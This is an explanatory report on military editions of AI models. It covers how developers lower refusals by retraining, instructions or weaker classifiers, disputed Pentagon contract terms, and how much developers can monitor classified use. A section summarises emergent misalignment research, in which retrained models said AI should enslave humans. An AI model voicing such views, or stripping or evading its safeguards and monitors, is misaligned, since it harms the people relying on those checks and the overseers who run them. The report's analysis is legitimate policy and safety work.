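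Training a model on military subject matter doesn't necessarily make it refuse less. EdgeRunner made one of its models by training gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly released weights, on military tasks. The original refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and the military version refused 96.7%. A supplier that advertises a model as "fine-tuned for defense" may therefore have changed what the model knows but barely changed how often it refuses.

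Changing the system instructions costs less than retraining the model. The instructions might specify that the users are cleared analysts and that classification markings on a document are normal. Whoever writes the application's instructions can make this change. In a system like Maven, that could be the integrator. How the developer trained the model still determines which instructions it will follow and which refusals will stay in place regardless.

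The third option is to loosen the classifiers or use fewer of them. A classifier typically scores each request or answer and blocks those above some threshold. The supplier can raise the threshold, stop checking for a whole category of content, or switch the classifier off. Classifiers probably caused the blank replies in the EdgeRunner test. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute such blanks to safeguards that run outside the model, which they presume would be fairly easy to remove for a military deployment.

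Refusal rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with safeguards. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83.3% of the veterans' questions when it reasoned before answering and 41.6% when it did not. An office that turned off reasoning to save time would have halved refusals on those questions without intending to.

All of these changes look the same to a user, because a request that used to fail now works. They differ in how much protection they remove and how easy they are to reverse. A supplier that still runs the classifier can return its threshold to the earlier setting in an afternoon, but restoring refusals to a retrained model requires replacing that copy of the model.

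### Does retraining change anything else?

Training that targets one behavior can affect others. The EdgeRunner team altered the weights of its 20-billion-parameter military model to suppress refusals, and the share of the veterans' questions that it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms. That is a small loss if the figure holds up elsewhere, but the scores measure competence, not whether the altered model would also help with requests that almost everyone would want it to refuse.

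*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger side effect of retraining. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The retrained model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, writing, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On questions selected to bring out the effect, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

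Other teams have reproduced the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared in openly available models from several families, including one with only half a billion parameters, and up to 40% of answers were misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also reports it in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior largely reversed it.

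These experiments don't show that government editions are misaligned, because the experimenters deliberately trained their models on harmful behavior. A developer preparing a government edition would presumably use honest, competent answers to lawful requests. In a comparison closer to this case, Betley and colleagues used examples in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. They also tested a model trained to comply with harmful requests, which is a cruder version of lowering refusals. It complied much more readily than the model trained on insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

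The purpose of the training examples therefore seems to matter. A military edition's examples could have a legitimate purpose and still involve helping to hurt people, and no published experiment covers that combination. The research is a good reason to test a retrained model's behavior broadly, not only on the requests the developer meant to unlock. Anthropic says it gave Claude Gov the same safety testing as its other models, and that testing may have included such checks.

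### What is known about each developer's changes

Anthropic is the only one of the four developers that has itself announced a model with fewer refusals. It says its Claude Gov models "refuse less" with classified information, but it gave no figure and didn't explain how it achieved this. Retraining seems the most likely method, because Anthropic calls the models custom, but new instructions or looser classifiers could have contributed.

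The scope of the change is also unclear. Claude Gov may only have stopped refusing to work with pages because they are marked "secret". That would remove very little protection, since everyone on a classified network is supposed to have a clearance and the marking is no sign of a leak. Or it may also discuss the contents of such pages, such as the workings of a foreign missile, in cases where public Claude would decline, which could remove more protection. The promise of identical safety testing doesn't show which change was made, because models can get different results on the same tests, and one altered to refuse less should score differently on some of them. On the available evidence, Anthropic's assurance deserves the same caution as OpenAI's.

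For Google and xAI, the main source on GenAI.mil is one sentence in a Semafor article, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti wrote that both companies had accepted the "all lawful use" clause and "even removed some model-level restrictions". He didn't specify which restrictions, or whether "model-level" meant trained refusals, instructions or classifiers. The article cites people briefed on OpenAI's deliberations, who may have known less about its competitors. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon immediately responded to him.

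The sentence is especially hard to apply to xAI because Semafor published it on February 11, 2026, more than six months before Pentagon staff could use Grok on GenAI.mil. xAI may have changed the product again before the launch. xAI describes its models for classified work as "government-optimized", which is too vague to show what was changed.

Google's April 2026 agreement for classified work requires it to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to a report by The Information that Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* relayed. If this is accurate, Google could deliver Gemini with all of its usual filters and still have to loosen some of them later. In the invented example, the Pentagon could ask Google to switch from the strict filter to the loose one, and the public would have no way of knowing.

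The reports leave unclear which "safety settings" this duty covers. The term would most naturally mean classifiers and their thresholds, but it could include trained refusals. It is also unclear whether Google may refuse a request it considers dangerous, or whether the government has made any requests. Axios contrasted the arrangement with OpenAI's, under which OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards.

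OpenAI's position on GenAI.mil was more conservative than its competitors', at least in February. Albergotti reported that OpenAI was offering the military the public version of ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, so the model might refuse some requests even though the contract allowed all lawful uses. The Decoder wrote that the deal lifted many of the usual usage restrictions but left some safeguards in place. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI changed the terms but not the model. They are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, which promised a "custom" ChatGPT with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", though "custom" may only have meant separate hosting and isolated data. OpenAI has not said whether the version that opened on August 31 refuses as much as the public one.

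OpenAI says it does not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training under its classified deal, and that it was and remains "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. These statements would still allow a model that has had safety training and runs behind classifiers but refuses much less than public ChatGPT. The word "key" also lets OpenAI decide which safeguards the statement covers.

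In the same statement, OpenAI accused other laboratories of having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails", but it didn't name them. Anthropic was an obvious target because Claude was then the only one of the four companies' models in use on classified networks, although OpenAI could also have meant Google and xAI, whose models were on GenAI.mil. Anthropic's own announcement gives some support to the claim that guardrails were reduced. There is also some support for "removed" in Semafor's sentence about Google and xAI, though Semafor doesn't specify the restrictions.

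It is unclear how far OpenAI can use its discretion under a contract that permits all lawful purposes. The Pentagon could argue that OpenAI breaches the contract by building in a refusal of a lawful request. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both sides cared so much about the wording because they believed "all legal use" language would make it illegal to design safeguards that intentionally refuse legal and otherwise safe requests. However, OpenAI claims full control over its safety stack, which suggests that it could build in such refusals.

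In its later principles for national security work, OpenAI commits to layers of safeguards, including "model behavior specifications" (written descriptions of how a model should act), and suggests misuse classifiers and audit logs where the risk warrants them. But it doesn't promise that military models will refuse as often as public ones, or set any limit on how far refusals may fall.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

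The most specific evidence about refusals in any government edition comes from contract documents whose status the parties dispute. The Intercept obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that it pursued with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. One document, labeled P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement from the previous summer.

Version P00003 defines OpenAI's Mission Models as "designed for national security use cases" and having "minimal refusal rates". It doesn't set a target rate, describe the problems the models are for, or give examples of requests they should stop refusing. According to The Intercept, two of the released documents contain a request of this kind.

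A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government and dated February 6, 2026, indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded P00003. This is good evidence that a final P00003 exists, but it doesn't prove that the text the government released is the final one, which is the point in dispute.

The Justice Department lawyer who represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit initially confirmed to The Intercept that the document with the clause was the final agreement, signed and executed. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

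Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then contacted The Intercept. He suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract, and that the document might be a draft, but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full account of how officials had come to release and confirm it, and said he would look into sharing the correct version. He then stopped answering The Intercept's questions.

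Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI didn't supply the full contract either, and The Intercept had neither version of the missing text when it published its report.

Both parties have denied that the clause is in force. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". By his account, the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

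Several facts cast doubt on the explanation that the document was a draft. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed documents and no drafts. None of the released papers is marked as a draft. Officials cleared this one for release, and a government lawyer vouched for it before anyone objected. Producing the signed text would have been the simplest way to settle the dispute.

Even so, the denials are probably correct about the phrase. Evans and Bliss made specific statements that the promised document could prove false, and the Justice Department lawyer did the same during a lawsuit, where misleading the other side carries a professional risk. Government offices also sometimes release the wrong file by accident. The lawyer's first confirmation may have been based only on a quick look at the file the Pentagon had supplied.

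But the denials are narrow. Bliss addressed one phrase in "active" contracts. Neither he nor Evans said that the Mission Models refuse as often as OpenAI's public models, and a contract could require fewer refusals with different wording. Evans's account also confirms that the Pentagon asked in writing for models that seldom refuse. In a statement to The Intercept, he described OpenAI's tools as supporting legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced". Those red lines cover mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A model could stay within these limits and still answer many requests that public ChatGPT would decline.

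Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That reading is possible, but the clause would also fit a model that has few trained refusals and runs behind strict classifiers. OpenAI says it operates its own classifiers on the classified networks.

Some refusals would have to be removed if the military wanted help with targeting. The Intercept found that consumer ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for drone strikes, a kind of request that a military planner might lawfully make. The clause does not show whether the Pentagon had such requests in mind or nothing more sensitive than classified reports.

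The February 27 amendment, dated three weeks after the signature document, still includes the heading on Mission Models. This suggests that the work continued after OpenAI, by its own account, had rejected the Pentagon's definition. If the amendment contains a new definition, the government has redacted it.

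## What uses do the contracts allow?

Whether a model's refusal is an error or a safeguard depends on what the user is allowed to ask for. Until 2024, developers settled this for military customers in the usage policies they published for all customers. They now settle it mostly in contracts with the Pentagon, and the public has seen only parts of those contracts.

### From published policies to private contracts

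OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when, according to The Intercept, the company deleted those words but kept a rule against using its products to develop or use weapons. Under the new wording, an army base could use ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries but not to design a missile. OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Gov a year later under this looser published policy.

Anthropic did not change its published policy, but in June 2024 it announced that it had written exceptions into contracts with a few government agencies it had selected. The exceptions covered legally authorized foreign intelligence work, such as tracing human traffickers or spotting preparations for an attack. Anthropic said its bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies.

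Those terms have probably loosened since. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He named only two uses that the company's Pentagon contracts had never covered.

In 2018, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. In February 2025, it replaced both promises with a commitment to appropriate human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

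A published policy is a weak protection because the company can rewrite it alone at any time, as OpenAI and Google did. A contract is stronger because neither party can change it alone. But outsiders can't tell when a term is deleted from a redacted contract, as they could when words were removed from the public policies.

### The demand for all lawful purposes

The Department of War (2026) made the new standard general policy on January 9, 2026, in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning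 models that don't reliably do what people intend.

The contract language prevents a supplier from objecting to a lawful use on policy grounds. Hegseth's instruction about the models themselves could also cover trained refusals, because these often enforce a usage policy. However, he didn't mention refusals or define a "usage policy constraint".

Under the lawful-use standard, the Constitution, statutes and the law of war set the limits instead of the supplier's own policy. Pentagon directives bind the department's staff, but the department's leaders can replace them without a vote in Congress, so they can remove any limit that exists only in a directive.

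Most suppliers accepted the standard quickly. By the end of February, OpenAI had agreed to it for GenAI.mil and classified networks, and a defense official had confirmed that xAI had accepted it. Google followed in April. The Pentagon used the phrase "lawful operational use" for the May agreements on classified networks (also quoted in Valinsky 2026, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*). The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven companies took the same terms as OpenAI, but Google's reported terms differ from OpenAI's, which is evidence against that guess.

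Civilian agencies came close to a stricter rule. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, released a draft clause for its AI contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies a license to use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting supplier terms.

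Unlike Hegseth's memorandum, the draft addressed refusals directly. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the rule would have applied mainly to system instructions and classifiers. It was unclear whether the rule allowed trained refusals. A supplier could have left them in the weights, but any refusal that reflected company policy would seem to have broken the rule.

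Industry objected, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. The revised license covers only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, an alert from another law firm, Wiley, reports that GSA also removed the ban on policy-based refusals. GSA took comments on the revision until August 3. If GSA adopts it, suppliers will keep more say over civilian uses of their models than over military ones.

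### Why Anthropic refused

Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir when Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating changes to their 2025 prototype agreement. According to The Intercept, Anthropic would not sign a follow-up deal for classified networks unless it prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Amodei describes these restrictions more narrowly, as bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

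Amodei objected that the law permits too much surveillance. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal little, but he argues that a powerful model could automatically combine scattered records into a full picture of each person's life, for the whole population. The use he fears may already be lawful, so anyone who accepts his argument needs a stricter limit than "lawful."

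He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement, mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability and that the Pentagon did not accept. He also accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

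Amodei said the Pentagon threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential. He published his refusal on February 26. The next day the administration moved to cut ties with Anthropic, which led to a formal designation and lawsuits. A few hours later, Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle to use OpenAI's models instead, according to *All Lawful Use*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

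Anthropic's account needs the same caution as its rivals'. Amodei says that the two uses "have never been included" in its Pentagon contracts, but the public has not seen contract wording that excludes them. Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI have spoken of "firm red lines" long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. A ban on fully autonomous weapons allows that work as long as a person makes every decision to fire, so it restricts much less than a reader of the headlines might suppose.

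OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about the law. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal" and had no plans for it, while Amodei wrote that some of it is legal. They may have defined surveillance differently. If it includes assembling profiles from purchased data, Amodei is right, and OpenAI's later negotiations suggest that it recognized this gap in the law.

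### The known terms

The table compares the publicly known terms for classified or other national security work. "Published text" means contract language that OpenAI chose to publish, and "leaked text" means wording or provisions that The Information reported from Google's agreement. The Anthropic column gives the terms the company wanted to keep in February 2026.

| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Anthropic |
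|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" (published text) | "Any lawful government purpose" (leaked text) | Unknown wording; an official says xAI accepted "all lawful use" | Wide military use with two exceptions (company summary) |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons and nationals, including with purchased data (published text) | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance (leaked text) | Unknown | No mass surveillance (company summary) |
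| Autonomous weapons | Must not direct them independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control (published text) | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight (leaked text) | Unknown | No fully autonomous weapons (company summary) |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Must not take over those that need human approval under the same rules (published text) | Unknown | Unknown | No exception claimed (company summary) |
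| Who may change safeguards | OpenAI, with "full discretion" (company summary) | Google must adjust them when the government asks (leaked text) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Supplier veto | None in the published clauses; OpenAI could terminate after a breach (company summary) | None over lawful government decisions (leaked text) | Unknown | Unknown; Anthropic says it never objected to a particular operation (company summary) |

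OpenAI has published more than the others, but its excerpts leave out parts that might matter. Its February 27 contract amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section could contain rules on who controls the safeguards. The documents released so far on xAI and Google have no such section, according to The Intercept, but the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks, so its absence is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight.

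OpenAI's summaries are also stricter than its contract. Spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects a rule of "no use of OpenAI technology" to direct autonomous weapons, but the published clause prohibits that only under certain conditions.

### OpenAI's clause on human control

Suppose that next year the Pentagon relaxes its policy on autonomous weapons to let software that defends a base against drones choose targets and order fire without a person approving each shot. An officer then asks OpenAI's model, running in a classified cloud, to read the sensor reports, pick the drones to hit and send the orders to the guns. The new policy permits this, and in this example no other law forbids it.

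OpenAI's contract prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This most naturally refers to the rules in force on the day of the request. Since the department no longer requires human control over this kind of defense, the prohibition doesn't apply, and the officer may use the system under the general permission for all lawful purposes.

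The clause on other high-stakes decisions works the same way. For example, if department rules require a commander to approve a suspect's detention, the model can't take over that decision. It can once the department repeals the rule, unless another law requires approval. OpenAI says its red line covers systems such as "social credit", but its published clause doesn't mention them.

Even under current policy, it is debatable how much the weapons clause prohibits. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), the main policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons but, according to CDAO's summary, requires developers to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human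 judgment over the use of force".

A commander might exercise human judgment without keeping human control, for example by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, then letting it choose its own targets for an hour. If that satisfies the directive, the directive may never "require human control" in the sense OpenAI's contract depends on. The Pentagon has described its policy more strictly, maintaining in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". OpenAI would want to rely on that statement in a dispute, although the directive's wording would probably carry more weight.

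The word "independently" narrows the clause further. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve isn't directing a weapon independently, even if the officer approves every suggestion within seconds. The clause therefore allows militaries to use the model for most targeting work.

The policy in this example may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave Hegseth until September 3 to issue an updated directive. The update must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", but the memorandum doesn't specify whether to loosen or tighten the rules. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a rapid revision might curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security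 published an article arguing that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. The article noted that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, which is also a problem for a contract that uses the term.

### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them. If that is right, the officer's request in the drone example would still breach the contract.

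The published clauses give this claim only limited support. The one dated policy they cite is Directive 3000.09 "(dtd 25 January 2023)", in a sentence that requires rigorous verification, validation and testing before anyone deploys AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this 2023 testing standard would still apply to the base's drone defense. But the sentence on human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date.

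The surveillance clauses also contain years, but only as part of the laws' names, as in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Congress has amended both acts many times, and a lawyer who cites them normally means the current version. The contract also refers to "applicable" directives, which suggests those that apply at the time.

An unpublished clause may lock in the rules that were in force at signing. OpenAI's public statement could also help the company show what the parties intended, particularly if the Pentagon knew of the statement and didn't object. If no such clause exists, OpenAI's claim holds for the testing requirement but is doubtful for human control.

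### The March surveillance clause

OpenAI's original surveillance clause banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", consistent with the authorities it listed. The clause could therefore have allowed monitoring under some constraint, and it might not have covered purchased data, which might not have counted as private. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the wording did not prevent the use of personal data from data brokers, the gap Amodei had described.

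On March 2, OpenAI announced new contract language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the use of commercially acquired personal information. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded to critics that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered".

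The change was an improvement. Suppose next year's relaxed policy also lets software search purchased phone-location data near military bases without an analyst's approval, and an officer asks the model to track everyone who attended a protest outside the gate. Under the February wording, the Pentagon could have argued that the data were not private or that the monitoring had constraints. The March wording prohibits deliberate tracking with purchased data, whether or not a person approves each search. Unlike the weapons clause, it doesn't depend on a department policy that requires human control.

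Two phrases could still weaken the ban. Its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might mean either that the ban is in keeping with the law or that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. On the second reading, the contract would allow surveillance that a statute permits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the government has long interpreted "applicable law" loosely enough to permit mass surveillance. The explicit mention of purchased data favors OpenAI's reading, because it would add little if the clause banned only what was already illegal.

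The other term is "intentionally". US agencies that collect foreigners' messages also pick up messages from Americans who write to them, and the government calls this collection incidental. A model that summarized the messages would process the Americans' messages too, even though the agency had targeted only foreigners. The Pentagon could then say that nobody had intentionally used the model for domestic surveillance. That argument would not cover the protest request, because the officer asked for the tracking.

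OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the services without a new agreement. The two clauses OpenAI published don't contain this promise. The Intercept (2026) wrote in March that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week had only raised more questions about how far the company would go for the government.

### Google's "should not"

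According to The Information, Google's agreement for classified work permits any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but it gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

In contracts, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" may express only an expectation. A court might still give "should not" some force, since parties don't usually include a sentence that means nothing. But Google would have a harder argument than a supplier whose contract flatly prohibits the use.

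If the officer with the drone defense request were using Gemini, the first question would be whether the new arrangement had "appropriate" human oversight. The Pentagon would point to its revised policy, under which one officer's decision to activate the system is enough. Google could disagree, but it reportedly has no veto over lawful operational decisions like this one. If Gemini's filters blocked the orders, the government could invoke a separate duty in the same agreement and ask Google to adjust the filters.

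In the same situation, OpenAI might be better able to block the use, even though its weapons clause would no longer prohibit it. The company says it controls its classifiers and could leave the block in place, but the published clauses don't confirm this.

Google's contract less clearly bars the protest request, because its reported text covers "mass" surveillance, and tracking one crowd might not qualify. Anthropic's proposed exception has the same problem, because Amodei's statement doesn't define "mass" either. OpenAI's March clause doesn't use the word, so on this point it is the strictest of the known terms.

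### Who should set the limits?

The government's case is based on democratic accountability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command running from the American people through their elected president to service members. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change a law, but AI executives such as Amodei and Altman are not elected. A practical argument is that if each supplier set its own limits, a unit that switched models could find in the middle of an operation that a permitted task had become forbidden.

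This is a good argument against letting a company approve or reject individual missions. Amodei accepts this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose contractors who share its vision. The dispute is over whether a supplier may refuse in advance to sell a product for certain uses, and whether the government may punish it for doing so. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), federal judge Rita Lin held in August that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not turn the contract dispute into a wider campaign against Anthropic.

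The democratic argument is weaker when the limit comes from department policy. Congress didn't write Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon can revise it. In the drone defense example, the customer would set its own limits and change them when they became inconvenient. An elected president still supervises the department, so this isn't lawless, but it is very different from legislators setting the rules.

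Amodei replies that surveillance law hasn't caught up with the technology. The obvious response is that Congress should update it, and that a company has no special authority to fill the gap until then. His reliability argument is harder for the government to dismiss, because a developer knows a good deal about how its models fail. A manufacturer doesn't usurp anyone's authority by warning against uses its product can't safely handle. The Pentagon can test the product and disagree, and Hegseth's preference for speed over perfect alignment suggests that it would accept more risk than Anthropic would.

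OpenAI has tried to accept the government's principle while keeping similar limits. It says it believes in working with the democratic process, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. But it relies on its own classifiers and staff to enforce its red lines. Brown went further than his employer, arguing that people's safety should not depend on trusting either AI companies or spy agencies.

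Critics reply that OpenAI's contract mostly repeats existing law. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best", but it appeared before the March 2 addition strengthened the contract. The Decoder reported that legal experts doubt the value of the red lines without explicit exceptions in the contract. The same article quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei, who runs a direct competitor that had just lost the work, called the contract "80% safety theater".

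The critics are largely right about the weapons clause, which requires human control only where the rules already do. Their criticism of the March surveillance clause is weaker, because purchased data is often legal to use. A ban on deliberately tracking Americans with it therefore goes beyond current law, unless the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" cancels the ban.

Repeating the law in a contract also gives the company a way to respond to violations. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's model to break a surveillance law, OpenAI could treat this as a breach and terminate the contract without waiting for a prosecutor or court to act. But this remedy covers only what the contract prohibits. If the department relaxes a policy and then follows the new version, there may be no breach.

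That would leave OpenAI's classifiers as the main obstacle to the officer's request, and the June memorandum may have weakened them too. Trump ordered agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system the armed forces depend on. He also told them to terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against this policy, with waivers of up to a year. A classifier that blocks a lawful request arguably prevents a use. If the Pentagon reads the order that way, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack would conflict with government policy the first time the stack blocked a lawful military use.

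## What does the developer know about military use?

A company can't act on a breach of contract until it learns of one. The value of OpenAI's right to terminate, and of the two exceptions Anthropic defended, therefore depends partly on whether the company would find out about a breach. Its chance of finding out depends largely on whose machines the model runs on.

### What a developer sees on its public service

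A developer sees nearly everything that passes between a user and the model on its public service, because requests and answers go through machines it controls. It knows which account sent each request, when, and how many other requests that account has sent. Its classifiers also generate alerts.

The combination is more useful than any single item. Someone who asks how to scan a network for weak points may be a student. If the same account sends thousands of requests overnight and pastes in a hospital's passwords, it probably belongs to a criminal. The developer can then read the conversations, close the account, look for other accounts that behave the same way and warn the hospital. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports based on such investigations.

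The main public source on how far this changes for military customers is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply-chain risk designation. According to the order, the safeguards on commercial Claude can detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic also keeps some conversations for training, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from users who opted in.

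When government staff use ordinary accounts, the developer can see as much of their use as it can of anyone else's. According to International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), WIRED reported that a contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to an unclassified Pentagon system for about two months. Accenture says an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations. If the report is right, the requests would normally have gone to Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could have seen more of this unapproved use than of the uses the Pentagon had approved.

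### Following one log record

Suppose a staff officer asks a model to list the ships that visited a foreign port last month. The software stores a log record with the time, the officer's account, the request, the answer and perhaps a classifier's score. The table shows what happens to that record under four arrangements, though contracts can change the details.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the record | Who may read it | What could lawfully reach the developer |
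|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's public service | The developer | The user and authorized company staff | The full record |
| Government cloud | The cloud provider stores it; the Pentagon normally owns it | The officer's organization; the provider in limited cases | Whatever the contracts allow, such as flagged requests or usage totals |
| Classified cloud | The same parties, on isolated equipment | People with the right clearance and a need to see it | The record, for cleared staff in approved facilities; otherwise only what officials release |
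| Integrator's classified system | The integrator or its cloud provider stores it; the Pentagon normally owns it | Pentagon users and cleared staff who need it for their work | Whatever the Pentagon lets the integrator pass on, under the same secrecy rules |

A developer may be unable to see records of how its model is used in a government cloud, even when they contain nothing classified. This is normally the case on Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI has promised to isolate the department's data in ChatGPT Mil, but it is unclear from that promise whether OpenAI's own abuse investigators can see flagged requests.

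A developer that sells through another company's cloud can know less about the final customer than one that sells directly. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* describes conflicting accounts from Microsoft and OpenAI of whether the US military was using OpenAI's tools, at a time when Microsoft was offering GPT-4 to government agencies through Azure. He argues that the arrangement gave OpenAI "plausible deniability for controversial uses", though that is his interpretation of the motive.

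In a classified cloud, the record is created on a network with no ordinary connection to the developer's offices. Before anyone could export it, an official would have to decide that it was safe to release. Removing the officer's name might not be enough. Even if the list of ships came from public sources, a particular headquarters' interest in that port this week could reveal a plan. For the same reason, even a daily count of requests might be too sensitive to send back.

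Claude Gov has a monitor, but Anthropic can't read its results. The monitor gives prompts a risk score and records it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It can't block a request or change the model's behavior. The log may therefore contain warnings that Anthropic would want to see but that only the customer or its contractors could find. It is unclear whether anybody reviews the scores.

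An integrator adds another layer of software between the officer and the model. Palantir and AWS operated the secure platforms and cloud services that held Claude on classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). In such a system, the officer might click on the port on a map and let the software write the request. One record would then contain the text the model received and its answer, and another would show what the officer clicked, read and did next. An investigator would want both, because the second may show what the answer was for.

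### Isolation, secrecy and contract terms

Technical separation, secrecy law and contract terms can each keep the record from the developer, and they call for different remedies.

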